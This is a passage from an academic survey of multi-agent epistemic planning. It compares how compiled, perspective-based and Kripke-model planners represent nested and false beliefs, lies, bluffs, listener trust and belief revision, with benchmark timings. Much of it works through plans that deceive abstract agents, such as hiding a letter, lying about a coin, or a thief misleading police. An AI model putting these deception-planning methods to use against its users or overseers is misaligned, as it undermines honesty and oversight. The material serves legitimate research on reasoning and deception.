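| Grapevine | 4 | 1 | 116 | 0.84 s | 0.08 s | 12 |
| Grapevine | 4 | 2 | 628 | 13.02 s | 2.35 s | 27 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 1 | 340 | 5.52 s | 0.83 s | 16 |
| Grapevine | 8 | 2 | 4,436 | 254 s | 337 s | 17 |

Corridor with seven agents and depth five would have about 1.16 million atoms, and the compiler ran out of memory on it. Muise and colleagues describe compilation as the bottleneck, which is true of most of their problems, but the planner took longer than the compiler in Grapevine with eight agents and depth two.

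Long plans cause less difficulty than deeply nested beliefs. In a simulated rescue with four agents and obstacles they did not know about, the planner found a 73-action plan in 0.59 seconds, after 8.57 seconds of compilation. The method also gets faster as classical planners improve. When Muise and colleagues replaced their earlier planner with a newer one, the time to solve the Grapevine problem with four agents, depth two and eight goals fell from 216 seconds to 2.35 seconds.

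They compared their system with EFP 2.0, which searches through Kripke models, on six Grapevine problems with four agents. On one with four goals at depth one, their system took 0.47 seconds and EFP 2.0 took 2,698 seconds. Much of this gap came from facts irrelevant to the goal. With these removed by hand, EFP 2.0 took 100 seconds. On a problem with two goals at depth two, the same simplification made EFP 2.0 faster than their system, at 0.91 seconds compared with 9.28. In this comparison, compilation did better for shallow beliefs and longer plans, but much of its advantage might disappear if EFP 2.0 discarded irrelevant facts automatically.

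### Translations that represent only knowledge

Two other groups translated problems with nested beliefs into classical planning, but their agents can only know a fact or not know it. *Beliefs in Multiagent Planning* (Kominis and Geffner, 2015) adapts methods for a single agent that cannot observe everything. It starts with the set of initial states that all the agents consider possible. For each initial state s, the translation records what would be true now if s had been the real one. It also records which pairs of initial states each agent can tell apart. If s was the real initial state, agent i knows a fact L when L is true now and would still be true if the real initial state had been any other that i cannot tell apart from s.

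In one example, agents a, b and c are in the first, second and third of four rooms in a row. Agent a has to find out whether q is true and let c know without b finding out. Agents hear anything said in their own room or a neighbouring one. The planner moves a to the second room, where it can check q, and then on to the fourth, where only c can hear it.

This is secrecy rather than deception, because b ends up not knowing whether q is true but believes nothing false. Kominis and Geffner assume that every agent knows which actions take place, so b knows that a has told c whether q is true. Their method cannot represent the letter plan. Everyone knows at the start where the letter is, so there is only one initial state, and under this assumption everyone also knows that Ann has carried it to the kitchen. Bob therefore knows it is there even when he is in the hall.

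In return, their agents can reason with statements that contain "or". In the muddy children puzzle, each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads but cannot see their own, and their father announces that at least one of them is muddy. With seven children, the problem has 128 initial states and 61,504 atoms, and the fastest of four planner configurations took 55 seconds. The translation grows with the square of the number of initial states, which can double with each additional unknown fact.

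Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, use atoms that record what each agent sees. The atom Sᵢ p means that agent i sees whether p is true, and Sⱼ Sᵢ p means that j sees whether i sees it. Knowledge follows from sight and truth together:

Kᵢ p ↔ Sᵢ p ∧ p.

Two facts, two agents and depth two require only 2 × (1 + 2 + 4) = 14 atoms, compared with 84. Planning remains PSPACE-complete, like classical planning. But an agent that sees whether p is true is never wrong about p. If Bob still "saw" at(letter,study) when Ann moved the letter, he would immediately know it was gone. The designer therefore has to delete the atom for Bob seeing at(letter,study) when he leaves the room. Bob then doesn't know where the letter is, but he has no false belief about it.

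Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a student who wants to read an exam in a teacher's office without the teacher knowing. If the teacher always locks the door when she leaves, the planner finds no solution. If she can leave it open, the shortest plan is for the teacher to open the door and the student to go in, read the exam and leave. Here too the planner controls the victim, since the plan includes the teacher opening the door. At the end, the teacher does not know that the student has read the exam, but the model cannot represent her believing that the student has not. Cooper and colleagues also had to forbid the teacher from leaving the room once she has seen the student read the exam, because she would otherwise forget it. They attribute this odd rule to their use of knowledge instead of belief.

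| | Muise and colleagues | Kominis and Geffner | Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent hold a false belief? | Yes | No, it can only lack knowledge | No, it can only lack knowledge |
| Can an action go unnoticed? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can an agent know "p or q" without knowing which? | No | Yes | No |
| What makes the translation grow fastest? | Depth of nesting | Number of possible initial states | Depth of nesting |

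Of the three, only the translation by Muise and colleagues can represent deception. Later projects use compilation for other purposes. *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind* reuses the encoding by Muise and colleagues, and *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, compiles goals that require one agent to know that another knows something.

### Objections and replies

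A fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to what an agent learns while acting. In *Multiagent Online Planning with Nested Beliefs and Dialogue*, Kominis and Geffner give an example with three people who each have a number on their forehead, one of which is the sum of the other two. They can learn more only by asking someone in public whether they know their own number. No fixed sequence of questions guarantees that all three learn their numbers, because the first to answer may still be unsure at the end. Kominis and Geffner therefore choose one action at a time as the agents gather information. Their agents share a goal, so the method does not cover a deceiver and its target. Muise and colleagues instead allow actions with several possible outcomes. For example, Ann can ask Bob whether he believes the letter is in the study, and the plan can continue differently after each answer.

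The ban on "or" is harder to get around. In one of Muise and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob each look inside an envelope that contains a secret. If Bob looks first, he already knows the secret when he sees Alice look, so the compiler can add that he believes she believes it. If Alice looks first, Bob sees her look before he knows the secret. He should conclude that she now believes either that it is true or that it is false, and work out which when he looks. The compiler cannot store that either-or belief, so Bob never works out what Alice believes. A deceiver who watches the target read a letter the deceiver has not read has the same problem. Muise and colleagues reply that classical planners usually lack "or" even for plain facts, and that handling it in full would make compilation require far more computation. They suggest adding only "knows whether", the case they meet most often.

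The fixed depth seems less serious, at least for simple deceptions. Most of the interesting uses that Muise and colleagues have found need only depth one or two. A false belief about the letter needs depth one, and a lie that depends on the target thinking the speaker sincere needs depth two ("Bob believes that Ann believes p"). The number of literals grows quickly with depth, because each level multiplies it by about 2n. For the two facts and two agents above, the total rises from 84 at depth two to 340 at depth three and 1,364 at depth four. Muise and colleagues hope to generate only the literals and effects that matter for the goal, which would delay this growth but not end it. The size of a Kripke model does not depend on a depth limit, so planners such as EFP have the advantage for deeply nested beliefs.

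*E-PDDL* objects that designers have to write out belief effects by hand. It gives the example of someone who peeks into a box to see how a coin lies. He then knows that the onlookers don't know how it lies but do know that he knows. A designer could easily get these nested beliefs wrong. The witnessing rule answers much of the objection, since the designer only has to state who notices an action. The smallest Grapevine problem takes fewer than 100 lines in Muise and colleagues' language, but took more than 12,000 in a semi-automatic conversion for MEPK, which lacks the witnessing and uncertainty rules.

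However, the rule does not help with the coin, because the onlookers' belief also contains an "or". They believe that the person who peeked either believes the coin shows heads or believes it shows tails. The designer would have to invent an atom for this belief and write its effects by hand. *E-PDDL* grants that explicit effects give the designer more freedom. For example, an action can make an agent believe that the coin shows tails whichever side is up.

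## Working out beliefs from what each agent has seen

Belief atoms, Kripke models and compiled problems all store the agents' beliefs and update them after every action, even if the goal never mentions most of them. Guang Hu, Tim Miller and Nir Lipovetzky built a planner that stores only physical facts and works out what an agent knows or believes when a goal or precondition refers to that knowledge or belief. The method first handled knowledge, in their 2019 preprint *What you get is what you see*, and they later extended it to false beliefs.

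### What an agent can see

Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2022), in *Planning with Perspectives*, describe a state by variables with values, such as letter = study, instead of by atoms. A perspective function fᵢ takes a state and returns the part of it that agent i can see. The designer writes this function, which must meet three conditions:

- fᵢ(s) ⊆ s. The agent sees only variables in the state, with their true values.
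- fᵢ(fᵢ(s)) = fᵢ(s). Applying the function again removes nothing.
- If s ⊆ s′, then fᵢ(s) ⊆ fᵢ(s′). Adding facts to a state never makes the agent see less.

In the letter example, suppose that anyone in the study can also see into the kitchen and the hall, but people in those two rooms see only the room they are in. After Ann has sent Bob out and carried the letter away, the state is

s = {Ann = kitchen, Bob = hall, letter = kitchen}.

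Bob's view is {Bob = hall}, and Ann's is {Ann = kitchen, letter = kitchen}. To find out what Ann can see of Bob's view, the program applies his function to her view. The result, f_Bob(f_Ann(s)), is empty because Ann, in the kitchen, cannot see where Bob is. Each further level of nesting takes one more function call, so the designer does not have to set a maximum depth.

Under the definition Cooper and colleagues use, an agent knows a statement if it is true and the agent can see whether it is true. Bob therefore does not know where the letter is. He also cannot falsely believe that it is in the study, because his view contains only true values.

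The planner calls the perspective functions through Functional STRIPS, an extension of STRIPS that Geffner proposed in 2000. An ordinary STRIPS planner checks a condition by looking up atoms. In Functional STRIPS, a condition can also call an external function, which is program code that takes the values of some variables and returns a result. A goal such as "Ann knows that Bob knows p" becomes a call to this code, so the search algorithm needs no special rules for reasoning about knowledge.

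The code can include calculations that would be awkward to express with atoms. In one test problem, two cameras on a plane each have a 90-degree field of view. The goal is for the first camera to see an object without the second being able to see whether it does. The planner finds six moves that take the first camera just outside the second's field of view while keeping the object in sight. In another problem, someone on a social network wants to tell a secret to four of five friends but not the fifth. The planner finds that this is impossible, because one of the four can read only pages that the fifth can also read. With one more friendship in the network, it finds a plan.

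To save time, the code treats a statement as unknown if the agent's view lacks the values needed to evaluate it. As a result, Bob, in the hall, does not count as knowing that the letter is either in the study or not in the study, even though this must be true. An exact version of the method avoids this by trying every possible value of the variables he cannot see, but that takes exponential time.

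### Remembering what was last seen

In 2023, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, in *Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*, gave the agents memory. An agent now believes what it last saw until it sees otherwise. The planner therefore needs the whole sequence of states s₀, …, sₙ that a plan passes through. What agent i sees in a single state is now Oᵢ(s), and fᵢ turns the whole sequence into the sequence that i believes took place. For each variable v and each time t, it does the following:

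1. It finds the last time ℓ, up to t, at which the agent could see v: ℓ = max { j ≤ t : v ∈ Oᵢ(sⱼ) }.
2. It gives v the value that v had at time ℓ. If the agent has never seen v, then v has no value.

Agent i believes p if p is true in the last state of fᵢ(s₀, …, sₙ). It believes that agent j believes p if p is true in the last state of fⱼ(fᵢ(s₀, …, sₙ)).

| | At the start | After send-out(Bob) | After carry |
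|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Ann, Bob and the letter in the study | Bob in the hall, the rest in the study | Bob in the hall, Ann and the letter in the kitchen |
| What Bob sees | Everything | Only himself | Only himself |
| Where Bob believes the letter is | Study | Study | Study |
| What Ann sees | Everything | Everything | Herself and the letter |
| Where Ann believes Bob is | Study | Hall | Hall |
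| Where Ann believes that Bob believes the letter is | Study | Study | Study |

Bob last saw the letter at the start, when it was in the study, so he believes it is still there. To work out what Ann thinks Bob believes, the program first builds her sequence. She sees everything until she goes to the kitchen, and then remembers that Bob is in the hall, so her sequence matches the true one. The program then applies Bob's function to her sequence. Bob last saw the letter in the study in that sequence too, so Ann thinks he believes it is still there.

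If Ann carries the letter first, Bob can see from the study that it is now in the kitchen, and he remembers this when he goes out. The planner therefore finds that only send-out followed by carry deceives him, although the designer wrote no effects on beliefs.

The same calculation shows how Ann can be wrong about Bob. Suppose he slips back into the study after she has gone to the kitchen. He sees where the letter is, but she does not see him move. In her sequence he is still in the hall, so she believes he is still deceived.

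### When one agent sees another look

Sometimes one agent can see that another is looking at something the first agent cannot see. Hu and colleagues use the example of a coin in a box. Agents a and b can always see each other, but an agent must peek into the box to see the coin. The coin starts as heads. Agent a peeks and steps back, then b peeks and sees the coin flip to tails. What should b believe that a believes about the coin?

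When a peeked, b could not see the coin, so b's sequence has no value for it at that time. When a value is missing, the program uses the most recent earlier value in b's sequence, or the earliest later value if there is no earlier one. The first value b saw was heads, so b believes that a believes the coin is heads. The same rule solves the envelope problem, in which Bob sees Alice read a secret before he reads it himself. Muise and colleagues' compiler could not solve this problem.

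The rule is a guess, since the coin might have flipped between the two looks. Hu and colleagues say that no choice is right in every case, and mention alternatives such as looking forward first or letting agents forget. In another of their plans, both agents peek and see heads, b steps back, and the coin flips to tails while a is still watching. Then a steps back and b peeks again. Now b sees tails but wrongly believes that a believes heads, because heads was the last value b had seen when a was looking.

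### Noticing that something is gone

The 2023 definition has a gap that matters for deception. Suppose that people in the study can see only the study. If Ann carries the letter out while Bob is sitting there, it leaves his view, but under the definition he still believes it is in the study because he last saw it there. The planner would therefore accept the carry action alone as a successful deception.

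*Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) uses a definition with a further check. An agent drops the value it remembers for a variable if it doesn't see the variable now but would if that value were still correct. Bob doesn't see the letter, but would if it were in the study, so he stops believing that it is there.

But the check applies only to the present moment. Once Bob goes into the hall, he would not see the letter even if it were in the study, so by this definition his old belief returns. The designer can prevent this by replacing the variable for the letter's location with a true-or-false variable for each room. Bob then sees that "the letter is in the study" is false, and remembers that when he leaves.

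### Beliefs that a group shares

Common belief is like common knowledge, except that the group's members believe p at every level rather than know it, so p may be false. Hu and colleagues show that common belief in p can arise even if the group never had common knowledge of p. In their example, a box contains the number 2. Agent a looks into the box and steps back. A hidden agent then lowers the number to 1, and agent b looks. Each sees the other look, but they never look at the same time.

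At the end, *a* believes that the number is 2 and that *b* saw 2, while *b* believes that the number is 1 and that *a* saw 1. Each is wrong about what the other believes, but they have a common belief that the number is less than 3. If *b* then steps back and the hidden agent raises the number to 3, this common belief becomes false and neither of them notices.

To work out what the group commonly believes without checking infinitely many levels of belief one by one, which is impossible, the program starts with the true sequence of states. It works out the sequence each agent believes in, then the sequences each agent attributes to the others, and so on until a round produces nothing new. In the example, three sequences remain. The one agent a believes in and the one agent a attributes to agent b both end with the number 2, but differ earlier because b looked later. The one agent b believes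 in ends with 1. The group commonly believes whatever is true at the end of all three. The number of rounds could in theory grow exponentially with the number of variables and the length of the plan, but in the tests it averaged between 1.65 and 3.5 per calculation.

One test goal is a deception involving group belief. Four agents in two rooms can tell the truth or lie about agent a's secret. The goal is for agent b to believe that all four commonly believe the secret is false, while the other three actually commonly believe it is true. The planner found a three-action plan in 5.9 seconds. For deceiving b and c together in this way, it found a four-action plan in 41 seconds. Hu and colleagues also presented this work at a planning workshop in 2025.

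### Solve times

Evaluating a belief takes time that is linear in its depth and polynomial in the number of variables and the length of the plan, but in a compiled problem the number of atoms grows exponentially with depth. Hu and colleagues compared their planners with the one by Muise and colleagues on Corridor and Grapevine. The 2022 problems involve no false beliefs, because the 2022 version handles only knowledge.

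| Version | Problem | Agents | Depth | Perspectives | Compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, 2022 | Corridor | 3 | 5 | 0.003 s | 29.5 s |
| Knowledge, 2022 | Grapevine, 8 goals | 8 | 2 | 0.27 s | 228 s |
| Belief, 2023 | Corridor | 3 | 1 | 0.3 s | 0.2 s |
| Belief, 2023 | Corridor | 5 | 5 | 0.5 s | 1,349 s |
| Belief, 2023 | Corridor | 7 | 5 | 0.8 s | No result |
| Belief, 2023 | Grapevine, 2 goals | 4 | 1 | 5.4 s | 0.8 s |
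| Belief, 2023 | Grapevine, 4 goals | 4 | 2 | 5,708 s | 9.7 s |
| Belief, 2023 | Grapevine, 4 goals | 8 | 1 | No result in 100 minutes | 5.5 s |

The perspective planners do far better than compilation when beliefs are deeply nested, but the 2023 version is much slower on Grapevine. Much of the difference comes from the search algorithm. The 2022 planner gave priority to states in which some variable had a value not seen before in the search, whereas the 2023 prototype used breadth-first search. The prototype took 5,708 seconds on one Grapevine problem, expanding 31,709 states and evaluating more than a million statements about beliefs, while the planner working on the compiled problem expanded only 17 states.

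Better search would help, but the method makes some standard techniques harder to use. Most estimates of the distance to a goal rely on the effects listed in actions' STRIPS or PDDL descriptions, and external code hides how an action changes beliefs. Classical planners also discard paths that lead to a state they have already visited. In the letter example, both orders of send-out and carry end in the same physical state, so this could discard the only deceptive plan. The planner has to compare histories as well as states. *Seen Is Believing*, Hu's doctoral thesis (2025), combines the method with several search algorithms and reports that it is more efficient than earlier epistemic planners.

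### Statements, inference and change

Because an agent sees only true values, a lie cannot make Bob see the letter in the study. The test problems work around this by using a separate variable for what people say. In Grapevine, sharing a secret sets this variable to true, lying about it sets it to false, and everyone in the room "sees" the result. Listeners therefore believe whatever they heard last, no matter who said it or what they heard before. The designer has to write code for Bob to weigh Ann's word against his own memory of the letter.

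The agents also draw few conclusions. They can combine memories from different times, so an agent that saw x = 1 earlier and sees y = 1 now believes that x + y is at least 0. But their memory holds at most one value for each variable, so it cannot hold "the letter is in the study or the kitchen". If Bob finds the study empty, he does not conclude that the letter is in the kitchen, even if it could be nowhere else.

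Agents with this kind of memory also assume that things stay as they were when last seen. Hu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Static Assumptions*, replace the remembered value with a prediction based on past observations. In their example, a thief drives out of sight of the police, who expect the car to continue at the same speed and plan to intercept it. The thief works out where they will expect the car to be and accelerates so that it is somewhere else.

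In one example, agent a's secret is a number that increases by 1 at every step. Agent a truthfully tells b and c that the number is 4 at step 1 and 6 at step 3. Then c leaves the room, and at step 6 agent a tells b that the number is 7, when it is really 9. At step 7, b extends a straight line through the last two reports and believes that the number is 7.33. Agent c, who missed the lie, correctly believes that it is 10, and b correctly believes that c believes it is 10. Deeper nesting of beliefs still adds little computing time in this version. With the same search, the total time was 0.53 seconds for a goal of depth one, 0.93 seconds for depth three and 1.33 seconds for depth five.

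Hu and colleagues also tried a prediction function that takes a majority vote among past reports, and it filtered out a lie that simpler functions had let through. This limited form of distrust works only if the listener has heard enough honest reports to outvote the lie, and it doesn't account for who is speaking or what the speaker might gain. If only Ann ever tells Bob where the letter is, he has no other reports to outvote hers.

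## Lies told to listeners who may doubt them

The target of Christian's Deception Planner believes almost anything it hears, so the deceiver only has to choose the right lie. A more realistic listener may already believe the opposite or suspect the speaker. A planner needs a rule for statements that conflict with existing beliefs to predict what such a listener will believe. The usual rules for Kripke models give absurd results.

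### An announcement that leaves no possible worlds

Suppose the letter is in the kitchen and Ann tells Bob it is in the study. Let k be the actual world and s a world where the letter is in the study. The usual update for an announcement would delete k, because the announcement is false there, so it cannot represent a lie. In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, Hans van Ditmarsch (2011) uses an update that keeps all the worlds and deletes only the listener's arrows to worlds where the statement is false.

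| Bob's belief before the lie | His arrows from k before | His arrows from k after | What he believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| He doesn't know where the letter is | to k and s | to s | The letter is in the study |
| The letter is in the kitchen | to k | none | Every statement |

If Bob doesn't know where the letter is, the update gives him the false belief that Ann intended. If he has just watched her put it in the kitchen, the update removes his only arrow, and he then believes every statement. Because that includes the lie, a planner would wrongly count the lie as a success. The same thing can happen to a mistaken listener who hears the truth.

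The update must also not change Ann's own beliefs. For a truthful speaker, logicians often replace "Ann says p" with an announcement by an outside voice that Ann believes p. If she is lying, this makes her believe her own lie, and because she already knows it is false, she too ends up with no worlds she considers possible. Van Ditmarsch therefore keeps all the speaker's arrows and keeps the listener's arrows only to worlds where the speaker believes the statement. If Bob thinks Ann knows where the letter is, he then believes that it is in the study and that Ann believes this.

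### Liars, bluffers and three kinds of listener

A speaker who says p may believe p, believe that p is false, or not know. Van Ditmarsch calls these speakers truthful, lying and bluffing.

He also distinguishes three kinds of listener by how they react to a statement that contradicts their beliefs. A credulous listener accepts it and ends up with inconsistent beliefs, like Bob in the second row of the table. A sceptical listener rejects it and keeps the old belief. A belief-revising listener accepts it and gives up the beliefs that conflict with it. In the film *The Invention of Lying*, a man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. She sees $300 on her screen, decides that the computer must be wrong, and gives him $800. Her beliefs stay consistent, so she is a belief-revising listener.

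A liar cannot always foresee whether a sceptical listener will believe a lie. In a riddle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each have a natural number, counting from 0, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne lies by saying that she knows Bill's number. Bill knows that she has 2 or 4, and she couldn't work out his number from either, so he doesn't believe her. But as far as Anne knows, Bill might have 1, in which case he would believe her and wrongly conclude that she has 0.

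A lie can also become true because someone believes it. Suppose Anne begins by saying, truthfully, that she doesn't know Bill's number, which rules out her having 0. Bill then lies that he knows hers. If she believes him, she concludes that he has 1, since only someone with 1 could now be sure of her number, and she announces that she knows his. She is wrong, but Bill can infer from her reply that she has 2, because with 4 she would have known that he was lying. He now knows her number, as he had claimed.

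### Arrows that depend on what the listener believes

In *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements*, Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023) built EFP 3.0, a planner that handles sceptical listeners. It extends the EFP family of planners and uses event models whose arrows carry conditions, as in Bolander's version of the letter example. The product update adds the requirement that agent i has an arrow from (w, e) to (v, f) only if the condition on the arrow from e to f is true in w.

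The conditions can mention beliefs, so a single event model covers listeners who react differently to the same lie. Suppose the speaker says φ while believing that φ is false. One event is the lie itself. Two others represent how it may appear to someone who hears it, one requiring that φ be true and the other that φ be false. Three more events cover people who notice that someone is talking about φ but don't catch what they say, and people who notice nothing. For those who hear the statement, the conditions work out as follows:

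| Before the lie, the listener | Worlds the listener's arrows can reach | Afterwards, the listener |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't know whether φ, and doesn't think the speaker believes φ is false | Only those where φ is true | believes φ |
| believes φ is false | Only those where φ is false | still believes φ is false |
| doesn't know whether φ, but thinks the speaker believes φ is false | Both | still doesn't know |

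In each case the listener keeps at least one possible world. The conditions for a bluff, which Pham and colleagues call a misleading announcement, are similar. A listener sees through a bluff if they believe the speaker doesn't know whether φ is true.

### The coin in the box

Pham and colleagues illustrate the method with three agents, A, B and C, in a room with a locked box. The box contains a coin, and nobody knows which side is up. Only A has the key. A is watching the box, but B and C are not. The coin is in fact tails up. A wants to find out which side is up and to make B and C believe the opposite. The plan has five actions:

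1. **A signals B to look at the box.** An announcement about the coin affects only those who are looking, so B would otherwise miss the lie.
2. **A signals C to look,** for the same reason.
3. **A opens the box,** because nobody can peek into it while it is closed.
4. **A peeks.** This achieves the part of the goal that concerns A's own knowledge. It also tells A which statement would be false. If A said "heads" before looking, it would be a bluff and might be true.
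5. **A says that the coin is heads up.** B and C have no opinion about the coin and no reason to think that A saw tails, so they believe it.

| | Sides A considers possible | Sides B and C consider possible | What B and C think A believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Heads, tails | Heads, tails | A doesn't know |
| After A peeks | Tails | Heads, tails | A knows, but they don't know what A saw |
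| After the lie | Tails | Heads | Heads |

B and C watch A peek at the coin, so they have reason to believe what A says about it. If A had peeked before signalling them, they would still think that A knew no more than they did, and would have good reason to doubt the announcement. But under the published conditions for a lie, listeners doubt the speaker only if they think the speaker believes the opposite, so the planner would predict that B and C believe A anyway. Under the conditions for a bluff, listeners also doubt a speaker they think is guessing, so they would doubt A's bluff but accept A's lie.

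The repair works for lies and bluffs, but another gap appears when the target finds out the truth, for example if B later peeks into the box. EFP 3.0's event model for looking keeps only arrows to worlds that agree with what the agent sees. B considers only heads possible but sees tails, so B is left with no possible worlds. The same model covers truthful announcements, so A could not correct the lie by telling the truth either.

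### How fast EFP 3.0 finds a lie

Pham and colleagues tested EFP 3.0 on the coin problem, on Grapevine, and on two problems set in corridors. In Selective Communication, anyone in the speaker's room or a neighbouring one hears what the speaker says. In Collaboration and Communication, agents look for boxes and tell each other where they are. Each problem also has a version in which the goal requires a lie. One version of EFP 3.0 uses breadth-first search, and the guided version prefers states that satisfy more parts of the goal. Each planner had one hour per problem.

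| Problem | Shortest plan | EFP 1.0 | EFP 2.0, faster version | EFP 3.0, breadth-first | EFP 3.0, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 7 | 163 s | 3.7 s | 145 s | 2.2 s |
| Grapevine, 3 agents | 5 | 179 s | 24 s | 1,288 s | 0.8 s |
| Selective Communication, 9 agents | 11 | 527 s | 16 s | 345 s | 3.0 s |
| Collaboration, 3 agents, 3 boxes | 6 | 2,420 s | 129 s | 2,222 s | 9.5 s |
| Coin, with a lie | 6 | No result | No result | 36 s | 1.3 s |
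| Grapevine, 3 agents, with a lie | 4 | No result | No result | 2,013 s | 3.4 s |
| Selective Communication, 9 agents, with a lie | 10 | No result | No result | 903 s | 3.5 s |
| Collaboration, 3 agents, 3 boxes, with a lie | 5 | No result | No result | 712 s | 82 s |

The older planners failed on the last four problems because their input languages could not describe a lie, so those failures don't measure their speed. The problems without lies give a fairer comparison. On those, breadth-first EFP 3.0 is always much slower than the faster version of EFP 2.0, which replaces Kripke models with a more compact structure. But EFP 1.0 returned wrong plans for two smaller coin problems that EFP 3.0 solved correctly.

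Lies also give the planner more actions to consider, raising the number from 24 to 42 in Grapevine with three agents. Breadth-first search took 4 seconds to find a two-action plan with a lie, 77 seconds for three actions and 2,013 seconds for four. The guided search is much faster when it works, but it solved only 22 of the 31 problems that required lies. It also may not find a shortest plan, and its solution to the Selective Communication problem with a lie has 13 actions instead of 10.

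In 2021, Muise and colleagues tested a version of Grapevine that included a *fib* action. Pham and colleagues overlook this when they describe EFP 3.0 as, to their knowledge, the first epistemic planner to handle untruthful announcements. EFP 3.0 does add bluffs and beliefs nested to any depth. The experiments did not compare the two planners on problems with lies.

### Listeners who trust or distrust the speaker

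EFP 3.0 treats all speakers alike. Its listeners decide by what they believe about the statement and about the speaker's view of it, never by the speaker's general honesty. Fabiano (2021), in *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, complained that existing languages for epistemic planning could not fully represent trust, dishonesty or deception. In the same year, Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies*, gave each listener an attitude towards each speaker. Suppose someone says that a coin is tails up:

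| Attitude | What the listener hears | What the listener then believes |
|---|---|---|
| Trustful | The whole statement | Tails |
| Mistrustful | The whole statement | Heads |
| Stubborn | The whole statement | Whatever it believed before |
| Impassive | Only that it is about which side is up | Whatever it believed before |
| Doubtful | Only that it is about which side is up | Neither heads nor tails |

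A trustful listener gives up a belief that conflicts with what it is told, and all agents trust what they see over what they believed before. B could therefore correct the false belief by looking at the coin.

In an example by Fabiano and colleagues, the speaker believes a coin is tails up and says so. The trustful listener believes tails and thinks the speaker does too. The mistrustful listener believes heads and thinks the speaker also believes heads, so it thinks the speaker is lying. The impassive and doubtful listeners still don't know which side is up, but think the others do.

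Mistrust makes it possible to deceive someone with the truth. If Bob mistrusts Ann, she can tell him that the letter is in the kitchen, where it is, and he will look in the study. A planner that can't lie could still find this plan. But if a trustful and a mistrustful listener both hear Ann, no single statement about where the letter is can deceive both, because they will believe opposite things, so she would have to speak to them separately.

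The designer lists the attitudes in a table, and each entry can have a condition. For example, Bob might trust Ann only if she has been in the study. The deceiver's planner uses the same table, so it always predicts correctly who will believe what.

### Rules for changing one's mind

Setting "tails" to true in every world the listener considers possible is simple when the coin is the only fact. When beliefs are connected, a listener who accepts the lie may have to give up other beliefs. If Bob believes that Ann is in the study and that she has the letter with her, and then hears that the letter is in the kitchen, he has to drop one of these beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. The theory of belief revision sets limits on such choices. Its best-known principles are the eight AGM postulates, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published them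 in 1985.

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Closure | The listener believes everything that follows from its beliefs. |
| Success | The listener accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | The listener adds only what follows from the old beliefs and the new information. |
| Vacuity | If the new information contradicts nothing, the listener gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | The listener's new beliefs are consistent, unless the information contradicts itself. |
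| Extensionality | Two statements with the same meaning have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion and subexpansion | Learning "p and q" at once has the same effect as learning p and then adding q, if q doesn't contradict the result of learning p. |

The success postulate requires the listener to revise its beliefs to include whatever it learns, so the postulates don't describe a listener who doubts what it is told. A planner still needs something like the attitudes above to decide when a listener accepts a statement.

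The AGM postulates concern a single agent. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, adapted them to a Kripke model that represents the beliefs of several agents, one of whom learns a plain fact. They split consistency into two requirements. The agent that learns the fact must end up with consistent beliefs, and no other agent's beliefs may become inconsistent as a result.

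They first prove that a crude method satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates. If the new fact contradicts nothing the agent believes, the method adds it. Otherwise it erases every agent's beliefs about the world and adds the fact. If Bob, who believes the letter is in the study, learns that it is in the kitchen, he forgets everything else, and so does Ann. The postulates allow this because they do not require anyone to keep old beliefs after a contradiction.

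Thielscher and Son then define a method based on event models. If Bob doesn't know where the letter is, the method removes the worlds where the letter is not in the kitchen. If he believes the letter is somewhere else, the method changes each world he considers possible just enough to put the letter in the kitchen. Other agents' beliefs about the world don't change. This method also satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates, and is much closer to what a planner needs.

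A listener who hears a lie and then a correction has to revise their beliefs twice. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl added four postulates for such sequences. One requires that if the later information contradicts the earlier, the listener end up with the same beliefs as if they had never heard the earlier information. The crude method violates this postulate. Suppose Bob has no idea where the letter is. He keeps all his other beliefs if he hears only that it is in the kitchen, but the same statement erases them if he has first heard the lie that it is in the study. The method based on event models satisfies the postulate only under restrictions, for example that Bob already believed one of the two statements.

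Thielscher and Son also state a theorem that a third method satisfies every postulate. This method changes all the worlds the agent considers possible, even when the agent is only unsure. But as defined, it seems to violate vacuity. Suppose Bob believes that Ann and the letter are both in the kitchen or both in the study, and then learns that the letter is in the kitchen. This contradicts nothing he believes, so he should conclude that Ann is in the kitchen too. The method moves the letter to the kitchen in both worlds but leaves Ann in the study in one of them, so Bob no longer believes that they are together. That would make sense if someone had just moved the letter, but Bob has only learned where it is.

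The adapted postulates restrict only beliefs about plain facts, so even a method that satisfied all of them would leave much of deception unaddressed. They do not cover what Bob should think Ann believes after she has told him something, although a liar depends on this. Thielscher and Son leave nested beliefs and the comparison of different accounts of announcements to future work.

### Past lies and the speaker's motives

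None of these planners models a listener who learns from experience how honest a speaker is. In EFP 3.0, a listener who has caught A lying about the coin will believe A's next statement about something else, because the conditions concern only the current statement. Van Ditmarsch suggests keeping a history of actions in the model to count past lies. With the attitudes of Fabiano and colleagues, a designer could add an atom recording that Bob has caught Ann lying, and make him mistrustful whenever it is true. But the designer would have to decide how many lies it takes to lose Bob's trust, and whether honest statements can restore it. The planner could then weigh a lie now against the loss of Bob's trust later, but only if its goal covered both.

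The listeners also don't consider why the speaker is telling them something. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves the speaker's intentions out of the logic, and the planners' listeners have no model of what the speaker wants. In the coin problem, A calls B and C over, opens the box, looks inside and tells them what is there. Real people standing beside the open box might well wonder why A doesn't let them look.

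## Plans that hide a goal or an ability from an observer

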